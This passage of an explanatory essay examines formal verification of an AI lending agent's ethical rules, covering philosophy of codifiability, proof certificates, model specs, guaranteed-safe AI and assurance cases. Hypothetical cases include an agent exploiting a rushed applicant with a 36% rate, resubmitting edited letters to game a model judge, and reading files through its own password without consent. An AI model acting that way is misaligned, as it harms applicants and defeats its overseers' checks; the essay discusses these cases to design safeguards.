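Two teams can also formalise the same rule independently and try to prove their versions equivalent. In the audit by Sosso and colleagues, comparing specifications exposed far more errors than trying to prove programs correct. But a failed comparison doesn't show which version is wrong, or whether both are defensible. When Claude was asked for several readings of the 105 problems where its specification hadn't matched the original, only 15 of the 290 alternatives it produced matched.

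A successful comparison can mislead as well. Both versions may contain the same mistake, or neither may be possible to satisfy. CLEVER tests whether specifications P and Q are equivalent by asking for a proof of

∀f ((∀x P(f, x)) ⟺ (∀x Q(f, x)))

where f is a program and x an input. If no program can satisfy either specification, both sides are false for every f, and the whole statement is true. Two unrelated but impossible rules would therefore count as equivalent. Sosso and colleagues suggest requiring an example that satisfies each specification. For a lending rule, this could be one application that the agent can decide without breaking it.

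Expert review is necessary for choices that no program can make, such as how long a robot should honor a refusal of help. But experts sometimes disagree and miss errors. In Zhang and colleagues' study, pairs of reviewers gave the same verdict on 76% to 91% of the translations in one sample. In another sample, most reviewers approved two translations that Lean later showed to be wrong, including one that omitted a condition without which the statement was false.

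Reviewers are likely to notice more problems with a rule when they have specific cases to judge. A loan officer may approve "the register shows consent" at once, but might object after seeing the case of an applicant whose withdrawal of consent hasn't reached the register yet.

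## Whether ethical conditions can be fully written down

A loan officer who objects to a rule after seeing a new case can have it amended, but the next awkward case may require another amendment. Philosophers disagree about whether this process could produce a complete set of rules. The arguments that it could not rest on the nature of language and of moral reasons. A further argument, from the theory of computation, is that even if the rules were complete, there might be no machine that could always apply them correctly.

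### Open texture

In 1945 the philosopher Friedrich Waismann described "open texture", the possibility that a case will arise that a word's definition doesn't settle. If a substance passed every chemical test for gold but gave off a new kind of radiation, the definition of gold wouldn't settle whether it was gold, because nobody who defined gold had considered such a case. Waismann distinguished this from vagueness. "Heap" is vague because people already disagree about how to use it. Setting a minimum number of grains would solve that problem, but no definition can cover every case that might arise.

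The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied the idea to law. A ban on vehicles in a park clearly covers cars, but it may or may not cover roller skates or a toy car. Applied to an AI agent's rules, the argument is:

1. Rules have to use general terms, such as "vehicle" or "consent".
2. Any general term can meet a case that its authors didn't foresee and its definition doesn't settle.
3. Therefore no set of rules settles every case in advance.

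For example, a bank that once defined consent as a ticked box had no reason to ask whether an applicant's AI assistant could tick it.

One reply is that a formal specification does settle every case, because each formula is either true or false in each state of the world model. Hart similarly wrote that if the world had only a limited number of features and people knew them all, they could make rules in advance for every possibility. A world model with ten yes-or-no facts meets that condition, and the bank could go through every combination. But somebody still has to decide whether "the applicant agreed" is true when an assistant ticked the box. If the bank settles this by definition, the rule always gives a verdict, though not always the one that the people who wrote it would have wanted.

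Another reply is that most cases are clear, so the agent can handle those and refer the rest to a person. This works if the agent can tell which cases are unclear. But when an assistant ticks the box instead of the applicant, the log entry is the same, so the agent would treat the case as ordinary.

A rule can also give the wrong result when its wording is clear. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller asked whether Hart's ban on vehicles in the park would stop veterans from mounting a working army truck there as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle, but keeping it out would not serve the rule's purpose.

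### Uncodifiability and particularism

John McDowell argued in "Virtue and Reason" (1979) that good moral judgement can't be reduced to a set of rules. However carefully someone writes them, applying them mechanically will eventually give a verdict that a person of good judgement would reject. Jonathan Dancy's particularism offers an explanation. Someone who borrows a book from a friend normally has a reason to return it to that friend. But if the friend stole it from a library, Dancy argues, having borrowed it from the friend is no longer any reason to do so.

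The argument against a complete code has four steps:

1. A feature that counts in favour of an action in one case can count against it, or not count at all, in another.
2. Which way it counts depends on other features, and there is no limit to the features that might matter.
3. A finite list of rules can provide for only some of these combinations.
4. Therefore no finite list of rules matches good judgement in every case.

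Suppose a loan applicant needs money by Friday. The urgency is a reason to lend quickly if the money is for a funeral, but a reason to slow down if the applicant wants to win back gambling losses. A program that always gave urgency a positive weight would get the gambling case wrong.

Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge, in *Principled Ethics* (2006), accept that a feature can count for an action in one case and against it in another, but deny that this rules out principles. A principle can include the exception, for example that urgency favours lending unless the money is for gambling. The argument against principles therefore depends on the claim that the list of exceptions never ends. Examples like the stolen book show only that a simple rule needs at least one more condition.

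Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith raised a different objection in 2000. People learn to use "right" and "wrong" from a limited number of examples and then apply the words to new cases, so right actions must share some pattern. Particularists can reply that people often learn a pattern they can't put into words, as they do when they recognise a face. A neural network might learn it too, and could then exercise good judgement without anybody having written down the rules. The bank could prove that the network had produced a particular verdict, but it would have no separate specification against which to prove the verdict right.

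Codification is always possible in a simple sense. If an agent's information consists of a fixed number of yes-or-no facts, a table can list the correct verdict for every combination. With forty facts, however, the table has more than a trillion rows, and somebody has to know the correct verdict for each. The table also omits anything outside those facts, such as a hospital stay that caused an applicant to miss payments.

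### Ross's duties

W. D. Ross took a position between a complete code and particularism in *The Right and the Good* (1930). He listed seven basic duties: to keep promises, make amends for wrongs, show gratitude, be just, help others, improve oneself and avoid harming people. Each duty is always a reason to act as it requires, but another duty can outweigh it. For instance, someone who has promised to meet a friend may miss the meeting to help the victims of an accident.

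Ross gave no formula for weighing the duties against each other, and he held that no duty always takes precedence over another. His view therefore conflicts with a priority ordering like Drechsler and Plump's. It also conflicts with Dancy's view, because Ross held that each duty always counts in the same direction.

If Ross is right, some ethical comparisons can still have proofs. Let vᵢ(a) measure how well action a fulfils duty i. Action a is better than action b, however one weighs the duties, if

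vᵢ(a) ≥ vᵢ(b) for every i, and vᵢ(a) > vᵢ(b) for at least one i

A proof checker could confirm that one action is at least as good as another on every duty if the choice were between two loan offers that are identical except that one hides a fee. It couldn't settle a case where a promise favours deciding today and the risk of harm favours waiting. Such conflicts could be common. If each of the seven duties were equally likely to favour either of two actions, independently of the others, one action or the other would be better on all seven in only one case in 64. In practice, many duties have no bearing on a given choice, so clear cases should be more frequent. Someone must also use judgement to supply the agent with the values of vᵢ.

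### The argument from undecidability

Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, describe a robot that has to make a choice with all the facts available. An engineer with a criminal past has written the software for a railway switch. She hands over the source code, and the robot holds her while it checks whether the software could ever send a train onto a track where people are working. If it could, the robot should keep her in custody. If not, the robot should let her go. The argument is:

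1. The right choice depends on whether a program would ever carry out a certain instruction.
2. No algorithm can answer that question correctly for every program.
3. Therefore no computer-controlled robot can always make the right choice.

The claim about algorithms follows from the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every program B and input y, whether B ever finishes running on y. Englert and colleagues turn any such question into one about a railway switch by constructing a switch program that responds to a signal n bits long by running B on y for n steps. If B finishes within those steps, the switch program sends the train onto the closed track. Otherwise, it stops without doing harm.

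Longer signals let B run for more steps, so some signal causes a disaster if and only if B eventually finishes. An algorithm that could check every switch program would therefore solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do. The switch program itself always stops after a number of steps roughly proportional to n, so a guarantee that the software is fast doesn't help the robot.

*Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024) argues from the halting problem that an artificial agent can't determine in advance whether it will find a solution or search forever. A time limit prevents an endless search. For example, if the bank's agent hasn't found an answer after ten minutes, it can pass the application to a loan officer.

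### Why certificates avoid the problem

Englert and colleagues' result applies to a robot that has to give the correct answer for every program. Checking proofs is easier, because a checker can reject any program that lacks a proof. The robot could require the engineer to prove that her software is safe and release her only if the proof passes. If the proof system was sound, the robot would never release someone whose software was dangerous. Englert and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement, in which the makers of intelligent machines must supply a specification, the software and a computer-checkable proof that the software meets the specification.

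The drawback is that some safe programs will never pass. To see why, suppose that every safe program had a proof. A computer could then run two searches side by side:

- One search tries every possible signal and stops if it finds one that causes a disaster.
- The other tries every possible proof and stops if it finds a valid proof of safety.

If every safe program had a proof of its safety, one of the searches would always succeed, because every program is either dangerous or safe. Together the searches would then answer a question that no algorithm can. Some safe programs must therefore have no proof. A stronger logic would prove some of them safe, but the same reasoning applies to it.

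Englert and colleagues acknowledge that the undecidable cases may be rare and contrived. The bank can largely avoid them because its agent can choose actions that are easy to verify. A condition on one application with a finite number of recorded facts is also decidable, though checking it could take too long. In practice, refusals are more likely to result from a prover running out of time or from a conservative world model. In Sun's Linux experiment, 109 of the 512 rejected programs were still rejected even with solver-generated proofs.

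The harm from a wrongful refusal varies by setting. When Linux rejects a harmless program, its user is inconvenienced. When the robot rejects a safe program, an innocent engineer stays in custody. If the bank refuses a loan to someone who qualifies, that person may miss a rent payment.

Soundness also protects people better from forbidden actions than from neglect. An agent that does nothing will never use data without consent, but it will break any rule that requires a decision within five days. Such a rule has to count a referral to a loan officer as compliance, or the agent may have no action it can justify in time.

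### Necessary and sufficient conditions

Defenders of certificates can accept that nobody will write down the whole of ethics and still certify part of it. Let C(a) mean that action a meets the certified conditions, and E(a) that it is ethically acceptable. The conditions are necessary if

E(a) ⟹ C(a)

and sufficient if

C(a) ⟹ E(a)

An action that fails a necessary condition is unacceptable, but one that passes may be unacceptable for some other reason. Defenders of formal verification propose certifying that actions meet a few necessary conditions, then leaving the choice among the remaining actions to a person or an AI model.

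Suppose an applicant asks the bank for 3,000 euros to pay for a parent's funeral on Friday. The credit file comes from a named bureau and the applicant has agreed to the bank's use of it. The two groups' approval rates are 3 points apart, and the agent has spent 2 euros of its 5-euro limit. The applicant's record justifies an interest rate of 12% a year. But the agent infers from the application that the applicant has no time to compare lenders, and offers 36%. Over two years of monthly payments, the applicant would pay about 1,250 euros in interest instead of about 390.

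All four conditions hold, and the offer is still exploitative. The bank could add a fifth condition requiring the same rate for applicants with the same assessed risk. This would block the offer. It also supports the defenders' case, because a bank can turn each abuse it discovers into a new condition. But the fifth condition wouldn't stop the agent from lending at 12% to the gambler, who might be ruined by the debt. A ban on lending to gamblers would also block a loan that a recovering gambler needed for a funeral.

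The original four conditions are probably not necessary either. One more credit check might show that an applicant can repay, but take the agent 50 cents over its spending limit. Paying for the check would break the bank's rule without wronging anybody. Even consent has exceptions, since the bank may have to open an applicant's file without it to stop somebody from borrowing in the applicant's name. A particularist would expect such cases, because a necessary condition is a rule without exceptions.

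The bank therefore has to compromise. Conditions that hold without exception are likely to be few, so they leave most decisions to judgement. Stricter conditions prevent more abuses but also block some acceptable actions. Accepting that can be reasonable, because a fixed limit still works when the agent's judgement is poor or when an applicant writes a letter to manipulate the agent.

For the rest, the bank could use an expert clause, which has a named person or model judge whether an offer is exploitative. That judgment may be wrong.

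### Boundaries and judgement at OpenAI and Microsoft

AI companies face a similar choice when they describe how their models should behave. OpenAI revised its Model Spec, its public description of intended model behaviour, on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgement where their instructions don't cover a situation, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. The document is now organised around five values: being faithful to what people intend, minimising harm, being honest and open, helping people decide for themselves, and acting with care.

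Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a structure in which OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions and found that the red lines had not changed and the order of authority was fundamentally the same. One rule became weaker because users can now override the instruction to control and communicate side effects, although the practical difference may be small.

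According to the revised Spec, a model that follows only the letter of its instructions is least useful in cases nobody anticipated, but one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" takes the decision away from that person. OpenAI says the model should instead raise what the person may have overlooked and leave the decision to them. If the bank had told its agent to charge as much as applicants would accept, an agent following this approach might warn the bank about the funeral loan.

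It is less clear what the agent should do if the bank insists on 36%. Faithfulness to the bank's intent favours making the offer, but care for the applicant counts against it. Mowshowitz notes that the five values often conflict, and he criticises many of the new examples because their answers are obvious and so teach a model little about difficult cases. This is a serious weakness in a document that relies on judgement, because it needs hard examples to give some of the guidance that rules can't.

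Microsoft AI's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* concentrates on human control. Microsoft published it on September 14, 2026, to set boundaries for its own models, according to *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026). The code starts from the premise that "people matter more than AI", in a passage quoted by the blogger Reece (2026). *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the 37-page draft aims to keep people in meaningful control of the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses human abilities, and is due to guide Microsoft's models from 2027. This kind of control implies that a model should leave a task unfinished if it could finish only by evading the people in charge.

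OpenAI's revised Spec has similar aims. Mowshowitz reports that it requires models to support shutdown and forbids them from getting around restrictions by delegating the work or acting indirectly. If the bank's consent register went down an hour before a promised decision, both documents would seem to require the agent to miss the deadline rather than get the file some other way. The two differ mainly in emphasis. Microsoft presents its draft as a way to keep people in control, while OpenAI's revision focuses more on situations that the instructions don't cover.

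Rules about whether people can stop an agent are easier to certify than rules about how well it treats people. The bank could write "after a stop command, the agent makes no tool call until a person lets it resume" as a condition on traces, and a program could check it. But the agent could meet this condition and still make the applicant the same exploitative 36% offer if the bank's staff chose not to stop it.

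Neither document is a formal specification, and publishing one doesn't show that a model follows it. OpenAI says its current models don't yet fully reflect the revised Spec, according to a Reuters report relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026). Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* includes a similar warning. It describes the intended character of the company's models in terms such as "virtue" and "wisdom". This is closer to McDowell's view of ethics than a list of rules is, and harder to turn into conditions that a program can check. A bank that relied on a model's judgement to set interest rates would have to test that judgement, for example with pairs of applications that differ only in how soon the applicant needs the money.

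## What remains to be trusted when a proof is valid

A bank that has proved all four of its loan conditions still relies on five kinds of unproved assumptions. The specification has to express what people want, and the world model has to include everything that can happen. The input facts, such as the debts listed in a credit file, have to be true. The checker and the hardware have to work. The agent must have no way to act without a proof.

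### An inventory for the loan

Only the first three groups differ across the four conditions. The last column shows one way to assign responsibility.

| Condition | What the bank proved | Group | What it assumed | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of the file | A named bureau's signature matches the file | Specification | The bank named suitable bureaus | Credit managers |
| | | World model | Nobody else can use the bureau's key | The bureau |
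| | | Input facts | The file describes this applicant | The bureau |
| Approval rates | The gap in the audit was at most 5 points | Specification | This is the right measure and the right limit | The bank's board |
| | | World model | New applicants resemble those in the audit | The auditor |
| | | Input facts | The records show each person's group correctly | The records office |
| Consent | The register shows consent and no withdrawal | Specification | A tick in this box amounts to consent | The legal team |
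| | | World model | Withdrawals reach the register in time | The register's operator |
| | | Input facts | The applicant ticked the box | The form's operator |
| Spending | Spending plus the next step's worst case is within 5 euros | Specification | 5 euros is enough for a fair decision | Lending managers |
| | | World model | No step costs more than its stated maximum | Suppliers |
| | | Input facts | The ledger lists every order | The payment tool's developers |
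| All four | The checker accepted each proof | Checker and hardware | Both work correctly | Their makers |
| | Each recorded action had a proof | No other way to act | The agent has no access of its own | The Airlock's operator |

A false entry in a credit file usually harms one applicant, but a bad specification can affect every applicant while all the records look normal. A bug in the checker could undermine all four certificates at once, but it is easier to guard against. Ciliberto and colleagues point out that if several checkers must all accept a proof, only one of them has to be sound. Extra checkers don't help with a bad specification, because they would all check the same wrong statement.

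Small doubts about the assumptions also add up. If each of the 14 assumptions has a 1% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 14%. If one is false, the proof no longer rules out harm, though harm may not follow.

### From compliance to safety

The commitment guarantee of Proof-Carrying Contracts covers the state that the Airlock records. Ciliberto and colleagues add two assumptions to extend it to the world. Let w be the actual situation, including the money charged and the rooms held, and let ρ(w, s) mean that the recorded state s describes w correctly, though possibly only partially or cautiously.

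- **Fidelity:** ρ(w, s) holds when the contract starts, and every operation preserves it from beginning to end.
- **Adequacy:** ρ(w, s) ∧ C(s) ⟹ Safe(w), where C(s) means that the clauses hold and Safe(w) that the situation is safe in the sense the parties intended.

The commitment guarantee gives C(s) at every moment while the contract runs, fidelity gives ρ(w, s), and adequacy then gives Safe(w).

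One of their worked examples is about hotel bookings. The state lists confirmations (b, d), where b is a reservation and d is the time it expires. The list describes the world correctly if, for every entry,

issued(b, d) ∧ (now < d ⟹ held(b))

In words, the booking service issued the confirmation, and the hotel holds the room until the confirmation expires. For this to stay true, the Airlock must add only confirmations that it has authenticated and copied correctly, and the hotel must keep every confirmed room until the stated time. The Airlock's developers can verify the first condition in its code, but a signature can't establish the second, because a hotel can send a genuine confirmation and then give the room away.

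Before the travel agency is paid, the contract must establish that the family still has the room. Suppose the confirmation expires at d = 18:00 and the Airlock reads the clock at 17:58. If payment starts at 18:01, the room may already be gone. The proof therefore needs an upper bound T on when payment starts. If the Airlock reads the clock at 17:50 and guarantees to start payment within five minutes, T is 17:55. When payment starts, now ≤ T < d, so the hotel still holds the room if it keeps its promise.

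The bank's consent register could issue entries that are valid for ten minutes. Unlike a hotel holding a room, the bank can't guarantee that nothing will change in that time, because an applicant may change their mind. It would have to tell applicants that a withdrawal takes up to ten minutes to take effect.

A specification can be inadequate even when every record is true. Ciliberto and colleagues describe a travel contract that requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require their dates and destinations to match. An unusable booking, with a flight to one city and a hotel in another, could satisfy every clause.

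Fidelity can fail if the loan agent has its own password to the credit database. If the agent uses it to read a file without consent, the Airlock's records don't change, so they no longer describe the world correctly. The bank has to take away the password. Adding unauthorised reading to the tool models wouldn't solve the problem, because every call might then break the consent clause and so have no valid proof.

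### When a model's verdict counts as fact

If the bank's expert is a language model that judges applicants' explanations for missed payments, relying on its verdict is also a question of adequacy. The record can be perfectly accurate about which model read which letter and what it answered, but the bank has also assumed that

verdict(letter) = yes ⟹ reasonable(letter)

and similarly that a "no" means the explanation is unreasonable.

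Even if the model wrongly rejects 5% of applicants' reasonable explanations, proofs that use those wrong verdicts can still be valid. These errors may fall repeatedly on the same kind of applicant, such as people writing in a second language, because one model reads every letter.

Even if each verdict is recorded, an agent that benefits from a "yes" can submit an edited letter, which may count as new evidence. If each version of a bad explanation had an independent 5% chance of passing, at least one of ten versions would pass about 40% of the time. The contract therefore also has to limit revisions.

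Applicants also need a way to challenge the verdict. If the contract defines "reasonable" as whatever the model accepts, nobody can show within the contract that the model was wrong. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest specifying when new evidence allows the expert to reconsider. The bank could also let a loan officer overrule the model, and later proofs would then use the officer's decision as fact.

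### The case for guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, proposes a framework for AI systems in general. A guaranteed safe system comes with a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model. The model has to cover the safety-relevant future effects of the system and its environment, and where feasible it should allow for too many effects rather than too few.

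Ciliberto and colleagues describe their contracts as developing this approach for agents that act through tools. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) also lists the approach among its priorities, and includes systems that meet their specification only with a guaranteed probability.

### Dickson's objections

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to systems of symbols and don't give strong guarantees about the physical world. For example, engineers used a verification tool to rule out certain faults in the software of the rover Perseverance, which landed on Mars in 2021. The guarantee didn't cover the landing itself, or even a defective transistor in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk to software. On those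 figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to about 40%.

Dickson's second objection is that the most serious threats are too complex to model. To predict precisely whether a new virus would harm people, one would have to simulate its effects on a human body over several years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Misinformation may be even harder to model, because a genuine photograph can mislead people when somebody presents it out of context, and a modeller can't know in advance whose minds to include.

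Even a perfect model would need accurate data about the starting state. Researchers at Google produced 1.4 million gigabytes of data from about one-millionth of a human brain, so a whole brain at the same level of detail would take about a million times as much. Dickson concludes that strong guarantees against most of the most serious AI threats are unrealistic in the near term.

Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, is less sceptical. He likes formal verification and wants it used alongside other methods, but thinks many papers substantially over-claim.

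### The defenders' answers

One reader replied that Dickson was criticising a more ambitious proposal than the one defenders had made. Proving that a DNA synthesiser can't make listed pathogens doesn't require simulating a human body, because the machine can compare each order with the list. This is a good answer for known pathogens, but a dangerous new sequence might not resemble anything on the list.

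Defenders can also reply that a world model doesn't have to be precise. If it allows for more outcomes than can occur, a proof that covers all of them also covers the one that happens. This works well for a cloud computing bill with a maximum rate of increase, but less well for people. A borrower might repay a loan, gamble it away or lose their job the next day, so if the model included every possibility, no loan could be approved.

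Engineers can also design systems to be verifiable instead of trying to verify existing ones. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark described what he called a toy example, in which a neural network had learned to add numbers. An automated method turned what the network had learned into Python code, and researchers then used the verification language Dafny to prove that the code adds any numbers correctly, including ones outside the training set.

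*The Singapore Consensus* includes this kind of extraction but notes its limits. A physicist could program a rocket-steering algorithm, but not the exact method they use to recognise their own mother. Judging whether an applicant's letter is sincere is more like recognising a face than steering a rocket.

Dickson's objections are therefore strongest where safety depends on how people or other living things respond, and weaker where engineers can limit how a system affects the world. A proof about the bank's spending limit can protect real money because a payment provider can refuse any charge above the limit, but nobody has a comparable way to ensure that a loan won't ruin the borrower.

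AI progress has not yet removed this difference. Dickson predicted that AI advances would probably not do much to improve the models behind such proofs until it was too late. AI systems have since become much better at finding proofs, as the Lean proof about fluid flow shows. But a better prover doesn't supply the missing measurements of a human body. *The Singapore Consensus* still described world models with formal guarantees as hard to build.

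### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has tried to put these ideas into practice through its Safeguarded AI programme, which has a budget of £59 million according to ARIA's *Funded projects*. The original 2024 plan was to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its actions.

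The plan changed in November 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that new AI models had repeatedly exceeded expectations. A dedicated team to develop AI for the programme's tools had become much less valuable, because many of the necessary abilities would probably arrive anyway. ARIA stopped selecting that team, and its *Safeguarded AI* page now lists this part of the programme as cancelled.

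Dalrymple's successor, Nora Ammann, published a new plan in May 2026. She reports in *Safeguarded AI* that ARIA has moved the £18 million for that work to modelling and verification tools. She also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before, so the programme now focuses on making society more resilient.

Its first applications are in cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids and water systems. A firewall handles network messages, which are much easier to model than people. Dalrymple explained the change by saying that the programme needed to have an effect sooner and that results come faster in information technology. ARIA did not present it as a concession to critics.

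The programme is due to end in late 2027. ARIA has allocated all the money for tools but is still accepting cybersecurity applications. Some of its theoretical projects have closed, while others continue, including one at Oxford on certifying AI agents. Ammann expects trust to concentrate in specifications and assumptions as AI does more of the proving. ARIA therefore also funds ways to help reviewers find hidden assumptions, and research on how the people affected could agree on acceptable risks.

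### Assurance cases

Many of the assumptions in the loan table will never become theorems. Engineers often deal with such assumptions in an assurance case, which is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system meets a stated claim. It has four main parts:

- the claim, such as "the drone lands safely if it loses its signal"
- the argument, which divides the claim into smaller ones and explains why they support it
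- the evidence for each smaller claim, which may be a proof, a test result or an expert's assessment
- recorded doubts, which are reasons the argument might fail, with any answers to them.

The workshop report *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), by Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, describes an underwater vehicle that inspects pipes and cables. The vehicle's designers drew up a structured argument in a standard notation and supported it with simulations, monitoring during missions, and verification of the neural networks that interpret sonar data. Another team studied a robot for grasping space debris and found that hardware limits affected some requirements that had seemed satisfied in simulation. The report concludes that assuring autonomous systems remains an unresolved problem.

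Ciliberto and colleagues use an assurance case to organise the assumptions behind a contract. For each assumption, the parties record whether they have proved it, made somebody responsible for it, reduced the risk that it is false, or accepted that risk. They can combine these treatments. The bank could prove that its payment tool records every order, make the bureau responsible for matching files to people, spot-check the consent register, and accept the risk that 5 points is the wrong limit. The bureau's promise to pay for mistakes doesn't show that its files are correct, so the bank still needs evidence of their quality.

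### A case for freely given consent

Suppose the bank asks to read an applicant's account payments as well as the credit file. It promises to assess anyone who refuses on the file alone. The claim is that the applicant's consent was freely given, and the bank supports it with four smaller claims:

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Recorded doubt | What a machine can check | What needs human judgement |
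|---|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant could refuse | A copy of the form | The "no" button may be hard to notice | The form has the button | Whether the layout is fair |
| Refusing had no cost | A proof that the same cut-off score applies either way | Some people may not qualify on the file alone | The proof | Whether the promise is realistic |
| Nobody pressured the applicant | Call recordings and complaints | Pressure may leave no record | The recordings are complete and unaltered | Whether a remark was pressure |
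| The applicant made the choice | A declaration, or a signed policy for an AI assistant | The declaration may be false | The signature | Whether the policy was specific enough |

The bank also needs a rule that connects these to the main claim:

could refuse ∧ no cost ∧ no pressure ∧ own choice ⟹ freely given

Once people accept this rule and the four smaller claims, a program can confirm that the main claim follows. It can also confirm that each smaller claim has evidence and that the evidence files haven't changed. But it can't establish that the four claims are enough. A lawyer might say that the applicant also needed time to think or the option of going to another lender.

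Recorded doubts are useful only if somebody investigates them. To test the second doubt, the bank could repeat its decisions for 100 approved applicants who permit it, using their credit files but not their payment data. If ten of them lost their approval, people like those ten would have to consent to the use of their payment data to get a loan. The shared cut-off score would still be in place and its proof still valid, but the claim that refusing consent brings no disadvantage would be false for them. The bank could let such applicants send payslips instead, or consider whether it has a lawful ground other than consent.

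### Assurance cases for ethics

Zoe Porter, Ibrahim Habli and colleagues at the University of York have proposed a reusable pattern for arguing that the use of an AI system is ethically acceptable. It draws on four principles: doing good, avoiding harm, respecting human autonomy, and justice, with transparency in a supporting role. Anyone using the pattern first considers the system's benefits, its remaining risks, and its constraints on people's autonomy, and then judges whether these are distributed fairly among everyone affected. Porter and colleagues illustrate the pattern with an imaginary robot taxi service.

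For the bank, the consent argument would fall under autonomy. Access to credit would be a benefit, and debts that people can't repay would be a risk. A program could count the loans and defaults in each group of applicants, but people would have to judge whether it is fair for one group to receive most of the good loans while another has most of the defaults.

Christopher Burr and David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute take a similar approach, which they call ethical assurance. They extend safety cases to goals such as fairness and explainability, and focus particularly on how a team makes decisions during design, development and deployment. The bank's evidence for the 5-point limit would then include why it chose that figure and which affected people it consulted. Although a machine can check that meeting minutes exist, a person has to read them to judge whether the bank took objections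 seriously.

An assurance case can also create false confidence, because the people who write it usually want the system to pass. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people preparing it had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway and had missed serious dangers. A bank could make the same mistake with consent, so somebody who doesn't benefit from the system's approval should look for reasons to doubt the case.

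### What regulators accept

Some regulated fields already use formal proofs. In civil aviation, DO-333, a supplement to the main software standard, lets manufacturers replace some tests with formal analysis. The specification there describes what the software must do, and the manufacturer still has to test how the software works on the aircraft's hardware.

The EU's AI Act gives formal proofs no comparable role. It generally treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Their providers must manage risks, examine their data for bias, keep technical documentation, build in logging and human oversight, and test the system against measures they set in advance. They normally carry out the required conformity assessment themselves. A certificate could support the documentation, and signed traces could help with logging, but the Act doesn't require a machine-checkable proof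 or let one replace the assessment.

These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment had postponed the Act's high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. The data protection rules on consent apply in the meantime.

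*Guardrails for growth*, published on November 18, 2026 by the UK Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identifies gaps that certificates might help to fill, including independent verification of safety claims and safety evidence before release. Tegmark goes further in *Provably Safe AI*, arguing that artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) should be illegal without quantitative safety bounds, just as it is illegal to sell medicines without them. Bounds for medicines come from trials and are statistical, so this comparison doesn't by itself support a demand for formal proof.

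A regulator that accepted certificates would also need to know that they applied to the system in use. Ammann lists this among the programme's open problems. A bank might prove a property of the agent it tested in March and then run a different version in June. An attestation could tie the certificate to the running version, and the regulator could publish the specification so that the bank couldn't choose a weaker one.
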